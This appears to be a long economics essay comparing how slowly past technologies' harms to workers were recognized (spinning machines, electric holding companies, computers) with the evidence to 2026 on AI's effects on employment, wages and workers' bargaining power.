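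Acemoglu and Johnson connect the collapse in weavers' pay to the power loom, but most of the fall had already happened by 1820, when factories employed only about 11,000 weavers. Overcrowding probably explains part of the early decline, because weaving was easy to learn and had attracted a great many people. Power looms spread much faster in the 1820s and kept pay from recovering.

The decline of hand spinning more directly challenges the claim that mass technological unemployment did not happen. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning employed about 8 percent of the British population around 1770, or 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. In 1851, less than 1 percent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

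Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The best is an 1834 government survey that 1,563 parishes answered. About a third reported little or irregular work for women, and another 14 percent reported none. He also looked at places that the writer Arthur Young had covered around 1770. Women could find work in all of them then, but by the 1830s half reported little or irregular work for women.

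These answers can't show how many women were unemployed, or how much of the shortage came from poor farming conditions in the 1830s. But some parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Mokyr and colleagues may have found little sign of mass unemployment partly because few people had tried to count women's irregular work.

Newer research on the Swing riots also gives machines a larger role. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found more riots in parishes that had adopted threshing machines. Those parishes might have differed in other ways, so the two researchers used soil type to isolate the effect of the machines. Farmers adopted more machines where the soil was heavy, and heavy soil shouldn't make people riot by itself. By this test, machines were still an important cause. There was less rioting where workers had other jobs available.

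People had seen the conflict in spinning by 1780, about 11 years after Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame. Cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee, which reported that year, that the small spinning jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patented factory machines mostly belonged to the rich. A booklet published the same year proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers. Schneider published his estimate of the lost work in 2026, about 257 years after the patent.

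### Did owners gain at workers' expense?

Economic historians also disagree about how British workers as a whole fared. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen named the earlier lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

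Allen thinks the pause was part of how the economy grew. New technology made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Owners saved much of them and invested in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, around the middle of the century, wages rose along with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer figures for national output and reached a different conclusion. He found that output per worker rose by 38 percent between 1780 and 1840. He also objected to Allen's calculation of the labor share, because Allen had adjusted wages for the price of what workers bought rather than the price of what they made.

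Suppose a worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sells for 10 pence a yard, and earns 60 pence. The labor share is 60 percent. New machinery doubles output to 20 yards, but the price of cloth falls to 5 pence a yard. The cloth still brings in 100 pence, and the worker still earns 60. If the price of bread hasn't changed, the worker can buy no more bread than before. But the employer's share hasn't grown either. The gain has gone to people who buy cloth, and in Britain's case many of them lived abroad.

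| Labor share of British national income | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

On Crafts's figures, owners of capital got a larger share of national income, but the gain came from landowners' share. He also thinks slow wage growth was a fairly good result for the time. If the pattern of earlier centuries had held, population growth that fast would have reduced real wages by about a quarter between 1770 and 1820. Instead they rose by about 12 percent.

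Allen had partly anticipated the objection about prices. When he divided wages by national income in the prices of the day, which requires no price adjustment, the labor share still fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. So the disagreement is also about which national income figures to believe. Crafts's are newer and more detailed, and I would not put much weight on the claim that labor's share fell. But both historians find that, for at least half a century, what workers could buy grew more slowly than what they produced. 175 years after Engels wrote, there was still no widely accepted measure of how Britain's labor share had changed.

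Steam power is the part of this history most like electricity or computers, but it came too late to explain the pause. Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and about 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, when wages were no longer falling behind. In *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), Crafts therefore concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a template for a general-purpose technology seriously harming workers' living standards. Schneider and Hillary Vipond, by contrast, argued in 2023 that the Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent large enough to compare with today's changes.

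Crafts calls the effect of machines on some workers devastating. By his account, handloom weavers' pay peaked at 276 pence a week in 1805 and had fallen to 75 pence by 1830, the same as in 1770. But he estimates that labor's share of national income rose over roughly the same quarter century.

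## What made recognition slow or fast

Cotton spinners told Parliament who would lose from factory spinning about 11 years after Arkwright's patent, while economists took 40 years to connect computers to unequal pay. At least six causes help explain why some conflicts took much longer to recognize, though each fits only some of the cases.

### When nobody knows who will lose

Suppose a new technology will affect 100 workers. It will cost 40 of them 10 each and bring the other 60 a gain of 8 each, but nobody can tell in advance who will be in which group. Each worker therefore expects to gain

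0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.8.

If the workers go by this average, nobody objects, and later 40 of them find that they have lost. (Workers who dislike risk might object anyway, since 0.8 is a small reward for a 40 percent chance of losing 10.)

The example reverses an argument in Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) about why voters reject reforms that would benefit most of them. In the paper's main example, 40 people out of 100 are sure to gain from a reform such as lower tariffs. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose the same amount, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 is twice as likely to lose as to gain, so they all vote no, and the reform fails even though it would have made 60 of the 100 people better off.

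Fernandez and Rodrik knew that the same uncertainty could lead people to accept a change that hurts most of them. They thought this was less of a problem, because the losers would find out and could vote to reverse the change. In a reply, *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone (2001) was less sure that voters would reverse such a change, because people move into the activities that a reform rewards and then vote to keep it.

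People rarely get to vote on a new technology, and in the example with 100 workers, a second vote wouldn't help the 40 losers because they are outnumbered. The winners have gained 480 in total, so they could repay the losers' 400 and still have 80 left. But once they know they have won, they have little reason to pay, so a majority may break a promise of compensation, as Fernandez and Rodrik point out. Compensation would be easiest to agree on before anyone knew who would need it, but nobody is complaining at that stage.

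Office work fits this explanation, because a bookkeeper in 1955 had little reason to expect harm from computers, and a congressional subcommittee didn't expect it either. The spinners of 1780 are an exception, because they could see which machines competed with their own.

### Why a million customers may do nothing

People who know they are losing may still not organize. Suppose a power company overcharges a million households by $3 a year each. A $300,000 campaign could end the overcharge and save them $3 million a year. But one household's contribution would hardly affect the outcome, and if the campaign succeeded, the household would get the lower price whether or not it had contributed. The company would lose the whole $3 million a year, so it has a strong reason to pay for a defense.

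The economist Mancur Olson generalized this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that even when members of a large group agree on a goal and how to reach it, self-interested members won't work for it unless someone forces them to or gives contributors a separate reward. He thought small groups do better because each member's contribution matters more. His theory is therefore mainly about why people don't act on a conflict they can see. But a group's failure to organize also affects what other people see, since it leaves the group with nobody to commission studies or testify at hearings.

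Olson ended with the "forgotten groups" that had no lobby, including consumers, taxpayers, migrant farm workers and white-collar workers. He exaggerated slightly about the last group, because an office workers' union had testified to Congress about automation ten years earlier.

American electricity customers in the 1920s fit Olson's theory well, since they faced a trade group whose members produced nearly all the country's power. But customers had also set up hundreds of city power plants. The theory can partly explain this. A city can tax its residents, so nobody can leave the neighbors to pay, and voting takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the benefit. Olson quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that most English people would vote to bring back their exiled royal family but wouldn't give twenty shillings to do it.

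The case of delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers is harder to explain. They are numerous, badly paid and scattered across cities, yet they got a European law about 14 years after ride-hailing apps appeared, partly, perhaps, because they could go to court first. A lawsuit needs only a few claimants, and a ruling can help thousands of people who contributed nothing to the case.

### Slumps and booms

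People are more likely to ask who is gaining at their expense when their own incomes are falling. Fernandez and Rodrik observe that large trade liberalizations have almost always come with a change of regime or an economic crisis. The American automation debate, which faded as unemployment fell in the 1960s, and the law against electric holding companies, which followed a crash, both fit this pattern.

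The turn against large technology companies came in good economic times, so recognition doesn't always depend on hardship. Press coverage of their power rose steeply from about 2017, when American unemployment was a little over 4 percent and falling. The 1955 hearings on automation also took place in a prosperous year.

The difference may be that in a slump people mainly ask whether there are enough jobs. When the jobs return, people tend to drop the subject, even if machines are still changing what those jobs pay. An online marketplace can overcharge its sellers as easily in a boom as in a slump.

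### When the sellers describe the product

Companies that sell a technology usually know the most about it and have the most reason to talk about it. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that influential people can decide which questions other people discuss and which options they consider.

Their clearest example comes from banking. In the 2008 financial crisis, leading bankers helped persuade the US government that its only choices were to rescue the banks on generous terms or watch the economy collapse. This left out other possibilities, such as keeping the banks open while making their shareholders and executives bear more of the losses. The insurance company AIG received $182 billion in government support and still paid nearly half a billion dollars in bonuses. The bankers didn't have to lie, because they believed in what they were doing and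 officials took them for experts.

Another of the book's examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who built the Suez Canal and then failed disastrously in Panama. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks Acemoglu and Johnson gave too little weight to his unusual situation. Lesseps depended on governments for money and military support, so he had to persuade a fairly small network of people, who perhaps had less reason than ordinary investors to check his plans. If so, persuasion may matter less when millions of people decide separately whether to buy a technology.

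The power companies' campaign against public ownership in the 1920s fits the theory that sellers shape the debate. The National Commission on automation is a counterexample. IBM's chairman had recused himself from its recommendations on computers, yet the commission still left out how workers and owners would divide the gains. Sellers sometimes raise the conflict themselves, as Samuel Insull did when he asked for state regulation of electricity.

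### Statistics made for earlier problems

Governments usually start collecting a statistic because they are already worried about a problem. The monthly American household survey began in 1940 as a way to count the unemployed after the Depression. In 1965 the National Commission could use it to find out how many people had jobs, but the survey included no question about computer use at work until 1984. Statisticians also have good reason to keep the old questions, because new ones make it harder to compare decades.

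Missing statistics can't explain the Swedish case as easily, because the records of strikes and power lines had existed for about a century before anyone used them to measure the effect. A government can add a survey question quickly if officials already see a problem, as the American government did for internet access in 1994.

### Machines, imports and immigrants

When several things change at once, people have to decide which to blame. In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc ask why populist leaders attack offshoring far more often than technology, even though the evidence suggests that technology has displaced more workers. They argue that offshoring benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, while automation does not.

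Better information may not change this. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about the risk of losing jobs to automation. The participants did not change their views on trade or immigration. They may have believed her, since someone can think that robots threaten more jobs than imports do and still dislike imports.

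It was hard to isolate the effect of computers on American wages after 1980 because foreign competition and weaker unions affected many of the same workers. But a legislature doesn't always need to know the cause of a problem to respond to it. Congress began paying to retrain displaced workers in 1962, about thirty years before economists had an influential estimate of how computers affected pay. A laid-off machinist needs a new job whether the old one was lost to a machine or to imports, but a tax on machines is harder to justify without knowing how much harm they did.

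### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described why a technology's harmful effects are hard to avoid. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his reasoning. To avoid harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but can't foresee what it will do. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

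Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution they would eventually cause. Now the pollution is well known, but cars are hard to change because so many other things depend on them.

Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes one way this dependence can grow, which Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners worry more about running short than about building too much, so they assume demand will grow quickly and build a lot of power stations. Customers get used to plentiful energy and use more of it. The forecast comes true partly because the planners acted on it, and by then the country depends on large power stations.

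Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to discover and correct, such as many small units instead of a few enormous ones. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that people who can't predict anything can't know how much to spend on it. He also thinks foresight is a matter of degree. The effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than the effects of cars had been in 1908.

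The internet fits the dilemma best of the three technologies. In 1997 the White House thought online commerce was changing too fast for detailed rules, and by 2026 a judge thought breaking up Google's advertising business would be too complex. Computers fit partly. Wiener foresaw that they would weaken factory workers' bargaining position, but he and most other early critics expected mass unemployment, not the widening pay gaps that economists later measured.

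Electric power fits this pattern much less well. Richard Ely and Charles Baker were writing about monopoly in the late 1880s, when a power station served a few city blocks. Congress was still able to break up the holding companies half a century later, when the country could hardly have done without electricity. The breakup was slow, lasting until 1955, but it changed who owned the power system without requiring anyone to rebuild it.

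Conflicts over income and ownership may be easier to correct late than physical harms like pollution, because a law can change a price or a contract without changing the technology. The main obstacle may be the people who would lose money under the law, since they have had decades to build wealth and political influence.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) finds that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and questions all three. Genus and Stirling similarly object that Collingridge wanted to include the people a technology affects but said little about how they could prevail against more powerful interests.

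### Not seeing and not acting

A long delay can mean that people didn't see a conflict, or that they saw it and lost. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize the second possibility. They argue that a few powerful people usually decide how to use a technology, and that the gains spread widely only when other groups are strong enough to push back. According to MIT's page about their book, working people's incomes stagnated for the first hundred years of England's industrialization. That is somewhat bleaker than Allen's or Crafts's figures, but their argument about power doesn't depend on exactly how long incomes stagnated.

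Langdon Winner had made a related argument in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", using the historian Robert Ozanne's account of a Chicago factory. In the mid-1880s its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, was fighting a union of skilled iron molders. He spent about $500,000 on molding machines that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had destroyed the union. On this account, McCormick understood the conflict, since he bought the machines to break the union.

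Winner's other main industrial example, the mechanical tomato harvester, involved no such plan. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could make good use of it. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. People noticed this too, and lawyers for farmworkers sued the university for using public money to benefit a few private companies. The university replied that the lawyers' argument would rule out all research with any practical use.

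Three kinds of evidence could help separate not seeing from not acting:

- **Complaints from the time.** If the losers described the problem in petitions or testimony, ignorance can't fully explain the delay.
- **What happened after good information arrived.** If ignorance was the obstacle, a response should follow fairly soon. If power was the obstacle, little should change until an election, a court ruling or a crisis changes who decides.
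- **Places that knew the same things.** European and American officials could read much the same evidence about Google, but the EU passed general rules for large platforms and Congress did not.

The comparison between places has a weakness, because people can agree about who is losing and still disagree about whether the government should do anything. Americans may have put more weight on free services and low prices, for example. With that caution, the evidence points in different directions for different conflicts:

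| Conflict | Did people describe it early? | What came before the response? | More likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory spinning | Yes, by 1780 | No effective response | Power |
| Electric holding companies | Yes, by the mid-1920s | Federal findings, a crash and a new president | Both |
| Electricity and Swedish strikes | Apparently not | No response to electricity's role | Knowledge |
| Computers and pay gaps | Hardly | No law aimed mainly at this cause | Knowledge until the 1990s, then unclear |
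| Sales tax on online shopping | Yes, from the start | A new majority on the Supreme Court | Power |

The sales tax is the clearest case, because Congress had repeated estimates of the lost revenue and never changed the rule. The case of the holding companies is much less clear, because the public learned about their finances in the same years that the Depression and an election changed who was in charge.

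Powerful interests can also keep people ignorant. Genus and Stirling describe how Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the company that sold the lead additive for gasoline, dominated research on lead in the 1930s. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling also blame unequal funding for experts and rules that keep important facts secret. The state commissions had a similar problem with the electric holding companies. Only a federal investigation revealed the profits these companies made on services to their own subsidiaries.

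## AI and workers' bargaining power: what has been seen so far

Companies have sold AI software for decades, but most current arguments about AI and jobs date from November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Wiener had given the first warning in 1949, when he wrote about workers who would have to compete with computers. The first official inquiry, a December 2016 White House report on AI and the economy, recommended strengthening workers' bargaining power. By late 2026 economists had measured several changes in employment but still disagreed about how far AI had caused them. The first binding laws dealt only with narrow matters, such as digital copies of actors.

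### What politicians say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words about AI and automation in each language, which left 19,411 speeches, and used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out those that connected AI to work. The model also classified whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. They did not tell the model each speaker's party.

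This left 5,317 speeches. The model's classification of whether a speech was about AI and work matched the lead human coder's in 97.8 percent of 538 cases. It matched a second coder's in 85.8 percent of 190 cases that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

Judging by the yearly figures, the share of parliamentary speeches that brought up AI and work roughly tripled between 2023 and early 2026, but only from about 0.2 percent to about 0.6 percent. Parliaments have many other things to discuss, so a small share doesn't prove neglect, but most politicians were not yet treating AI and work as a major conflict.

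When speakers proposed a response, it was usually to help AI spread:

| Response | Examples | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Worker safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, courses in how to use AI | 20.6% |
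| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income | 2.3% |

The parties differed much more over what AI means for workers than over how often they mentioned it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear position described AI as a threat. Among liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 percent of such speeches mentioned an opportunity, and about a third mentioned a threat. Social democrats mentioned both about equally often but on balance preferred promoting AI to restricting it. Greens worried more about the threat and split evenly between promoting AI and restricting it.

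The radical right's enthusiasm for AI is surprising, because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for radical right parties. Chueri and Törnberg think these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries than about protecting workers from their employers. Parties in government were also somewhat more favorable to AI than parties in opposition.

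Hardly anyone asked for compensation. The researchers suggest there may not yet be a stable group of people who know they have lost. That fits the previous section's argument about workers who don't yet know whether they will lose.

The speeches about threats were mostly about lost jobs and income, which made up 53.1 percent of their content, while control over people at work made up 19.5 percent. Even the speeches that favored regulation were more often about copyright and the creative industries (36.1 percent) than about software that manages workers, platform work and human oversight (13.0 percent). Since 21.8 percent of all the responses favored regulation, the latter subjects would account for only about 3 percent of the total. These topic shares are less reliable than the main results because they come from a computer's grouping of short summaries, but they suggest the same imbalance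 as in the American automation debate of the 1950s and 1960s.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, updated a study they first released in August 2025. They followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They divided occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle help with or do.

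Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left 19 percent fewer young workers in the exposed occupations than if their number had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

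Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent. These gains are far from the losses that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025, although the period he gave has not ended. He said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

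The declines came mostly from firms hiring fewer young workers, rather than from young workers losing their jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Employment fell most where people used Anthropic's AI model Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it to help them do the tasks themselves. One possible explanation is that beginners mainly offer knowledge from courses and manuals, which AI can also supply, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down.

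There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so something else that hurt young graduates could produce the same pattern. In one comparison, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, but only 9 points less after an adjustment for education. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduced the difference from 19 points to 6, which could easily be due to chance. However, the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of work graduates do. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early signs, not proof of cause.

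### Danish workers who use chatbots

Researchers in Denmark can test this more directly because they can find out who uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. In late 2024 they received answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, and linked these answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. They compared how pay had changed since ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and for similar people who didn't use chatbots.

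Two years after the release, chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction, even for people who used chatbots every day. The 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had already described the economic effects as minimal.

Work itself was changing, however. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own versions and trained people to use them, 93 percent of workers had tried one at work and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. About 17 percent of users at workplaces with active AI programs had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced.

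Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks for their employer. If they got more done for the same pay, the gain must have gone to employers or customers. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check whether profits had risen, because their financial data on firms ended in 2022. Users may also have overestimated how much time they saved.

Young people's employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that hadn't. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the American findings, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because a firm may stop hiring if it expects to use AI later or is losing customers to competitors that already use it.

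Comparing AI users with nonusers also misses any effect that both groups share. For example, if employers can threaten to use AI, wages may fall even at firms that have never bought it. Krueger's study of computers and pay had the same weakness.

The Danish records also ended earlier, in December 2024, while the American ones continued until June 2026. The American gap kept growing between those dates, so pay could have been steady in Denmark in 2024 even if AI hurt young Americans in 2026.

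### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centers

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit, reported that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

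As in the ADP data, the shortfall in employment came mostly from reduced hiring. In industries that used a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers warn that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Still, Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that finance, information and business services normally add jobs except in recessions, yet they cut jobs over three years of solid economic growth.

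Call centers are a useful test because chatbots can answer many of the questions their workers handle. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a decline. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew about as fast as other office work before ChatGPT, but then fell behind.

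Evidence from the Philippines seems to contradict this. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, reports that the country's call centers and related businesses added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. But that figure comes from an industry association and includes other outsourced office work. Punongbayan also warns that employment might have grown faster without AI, and that total employment can grow even while some types of jobs are being lost.

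Both findings could be right. A company in a rich country can close its call center and send the remaining work to Manila, so employment can fall worldwide while it rises in the Philippines. AI may encourage this. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when technology helps people communicate across languages. An early translation tool on eBay, for instance, had increased exports by 17.5 percent.

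In June 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement was still limited, according to The Straits Times. There is still no estimate of AI's effect on employment that most specialists accept, and there are even fewer estimates of its effect on bargaining power.

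### When the next job is harder to find

If companies hire fewer people, those who already have jobs also have fewer places to go, which weakens their bargaining power.

The wage formula from the first section shows how this could affect pay. Suppose a customer service worker produces output worth 45. A worker who left would have a 75 percent chance of finding a similar job that pays 40, and would otherwise work in a shop for 20. Expected pay after leaving is therefore 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35. If worker and employer split the surplus evenly, the wage is 35 + 0.5 × (45 − 35) = 40.

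Now suppose AI makes similar jobs scarcer, so that the chance of finding one falls to 50 percent. The alternative is then worth 30, and the wage falls to 37.5. Everyone else in the occupation also has a worse alternative, so similar jobs pay less too. That lowers the value of the alternative further, and the wage settles at about 36.7.

AI may also make the worker more productive. A 2025 study found that an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. If the value of the worker's output rises by 15 percent, the wage settles at about 41.2.

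| | Chance of a similar job | Output | Wage | Wage as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 75% | 45 | 40 | 89% |
| Similar jobs become scarcer | 50% | 45 | 36.7 | 81% |
| Similar jobs become scarcer and AI raises output | 50% | 51.8 | 41.2 | 80% |

In the last row, the worker gets a small raise despite having less bargaining power than before. The steady pay that researchers have found so far is therefore consistent with weaker bargaining power, but also with AI having had no effect. After the Austrian benefit reforms, wages responded to workers' alternatives much less than the formula predicts.

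The direct evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted by employing fewer young people rather than by cutting base pay. But a firm's payroll records can't show what happened to the people it didn't hire. If the firm now hires only its strongest applicants, the average pay of the beginners it hires could stay steady even if beginners as a group do worse.

Revelio Labs tracked people who left call center work in middle-income countries for other jobs. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, software or similar roles, where the typical salary was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This suggests that many call center workers had poor alternatives, though it doesn't show that AI made those alternatives worse.

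Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and departures had fallen among American workers of all ages since 2022. Workers who expect to have trouble finding another job are less likely to quit, so the fall in departures may be a sign of weaker bargaining power. However, departures also fell in the occupations least exposed to AI, so AI is probably not the main reason.

Monitoring software could weaken workers' bargaining power in a different way. An employer who can't see how hard people work may pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if they are caught slacking. Once software can cheaply track every call or keystroke, the employer has less reason to pay extra. Payroll records don't show who is being monitored, so studies like the one based on ADP's data can't detect this effect. The clearest evidence of companies using software to control workers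 still comes from delivery and ride-hailing apps.

### Strikes and contract clauses on AI

The most visible fight over the terms on which people work with AI took place in Hollywood, where film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their complaints included low pay from streaming services, but they also wanted limits on AI. The studios at first offered only annual meetings to discuss new technology.

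The writers worried that a studio could have a chatbot produce a rough script and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't treat AI text as original source material, which protects the writer's fee and credit. The studio must also tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated, and it can't require them to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract allows the technology and mainly protects the writers' share of the money made from it.

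Film and television actors won a related protection that year after a 118-day strike. Studios generally need an actor's consent to make and use a digital copy of them, and have to pay for it. Video game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024 and stayed out for almost a year before reaching a deal with similar rules.

Writers' and actors' disputes over AI came much sooner than one would expect from the Swedish strikes of the 1910s, in which hardly anyone mentioned electricity. Writers and actors could easily see what they might lose to AI, and they already had strong unions. Most American office workers have no union, and union contracts don't cover young people who haven't been hired.

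A contract binds only the companies that sign it. In September 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, California passed a law that protects performers who have neither a union nor a lawyer. It voids vague contract terms that would let an employer use a digital copy in place of the performer's own work. Since February 2025, EU law has also barred employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Neither law affects the pay of a typical accountant or call center worker.

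### Is the problem AI or weak workers?

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, published in October 2026, the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI could hold down wages even in jobs it can't do. He says companies are spending so much on AI that there is less money for other projects, especially housing and factories. Data centers are expensive but employ very few people, far fewer than a factory or an office building of the same cost would. As investment moves into data centers, employers need fewer workers than they otherwise would.

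Krugman expects slower wage growth, and perhaps falling real wages, but not mass unemployment. He also expects more of the national income to go to owners of capital. He thinks this will increase the political power of the very rich, because a small number of people own much of the capital.

The argument depends on how much AI spending displaces other investment. If some of the money comes from abroad, or would otherwise have sat idle, companies can build data centers without giving up as many factories. Building them also provides construction jobs.

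Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute took a different view in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (March 2024). They argue that wages have grown slowly because deliberate policy choices weakened unions and let the minimum wage lose value. Economists at the institute had also blamed policy for earlier wage inequality. Bivens and Zipperer think people blame technology too often, and call this "a distraction from these deeper problems". They think the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position.

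Both sides would expect the same technology to hurt workers less where workers are stronger. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI will do more harm because it has arrived in a country that is already very unequal, and asks readers to imagine it arriving in the much more equal America of the 1950s or 1960s.

Krugman disagrees with Bivens and Zipperer about what would happen if policy stayed the same. He argues that AI investment by itself reduces the demand for labor, so wages would suffer even if unions and the minimum wage were no weaker than before. Bivens and Zipperer see the imbalance of power as the root cause, and technology as a threat mainly because of it. Stronger unions might help workers claim a larger share of the gains under either account, but if Krugman is right, they would not replace the factories and houses that went unbuilt because of AI investment.

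Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, which would address both concerns. According to Irwin and Brown, he argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when they have several job offers. The National Commission on automation made a similar proposal for public jobs in 1966.

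Current studies can't settle the disagreement. Most compare occupations that AI could affect directly with occupations it couldn't, such as house building. If Krugman is right, construction workers are losing too, so the comparison understates the damage.

The Danish results also give little support to the other side. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay in any of the 11 occupations, including those where employers set pay more flexibly, which makes it less likely that strong unions explain why pay held steady in Denmark. A further fall in the labor share would also be hard to interpret, because Krugman himself says it was falling rapidly before the AI boom.

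## AI and the capacity of governments

Governments could also lose revenue if income moves from workers to owners, because they collect much of it from wages. AI could weaken them in other ways too. Companies may learn things that officials don't know, and a state that can run on machines may have less reason to keep its citizens satisfied. But AI could also make governments more capable, for example by helping them catch tax evaders. Researchers have measured these effects much less than AI's effects on jobs.

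### Five points of national income

Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about two-thirds of all tax revenue in the United States and about half in Britain, according to OECD tax statistics. Some of the income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and pensions. If 70 percent of income tax comes from wages, taxes on labor provide a little over half of tax revenue in the United States and about 40 percent in Britain.

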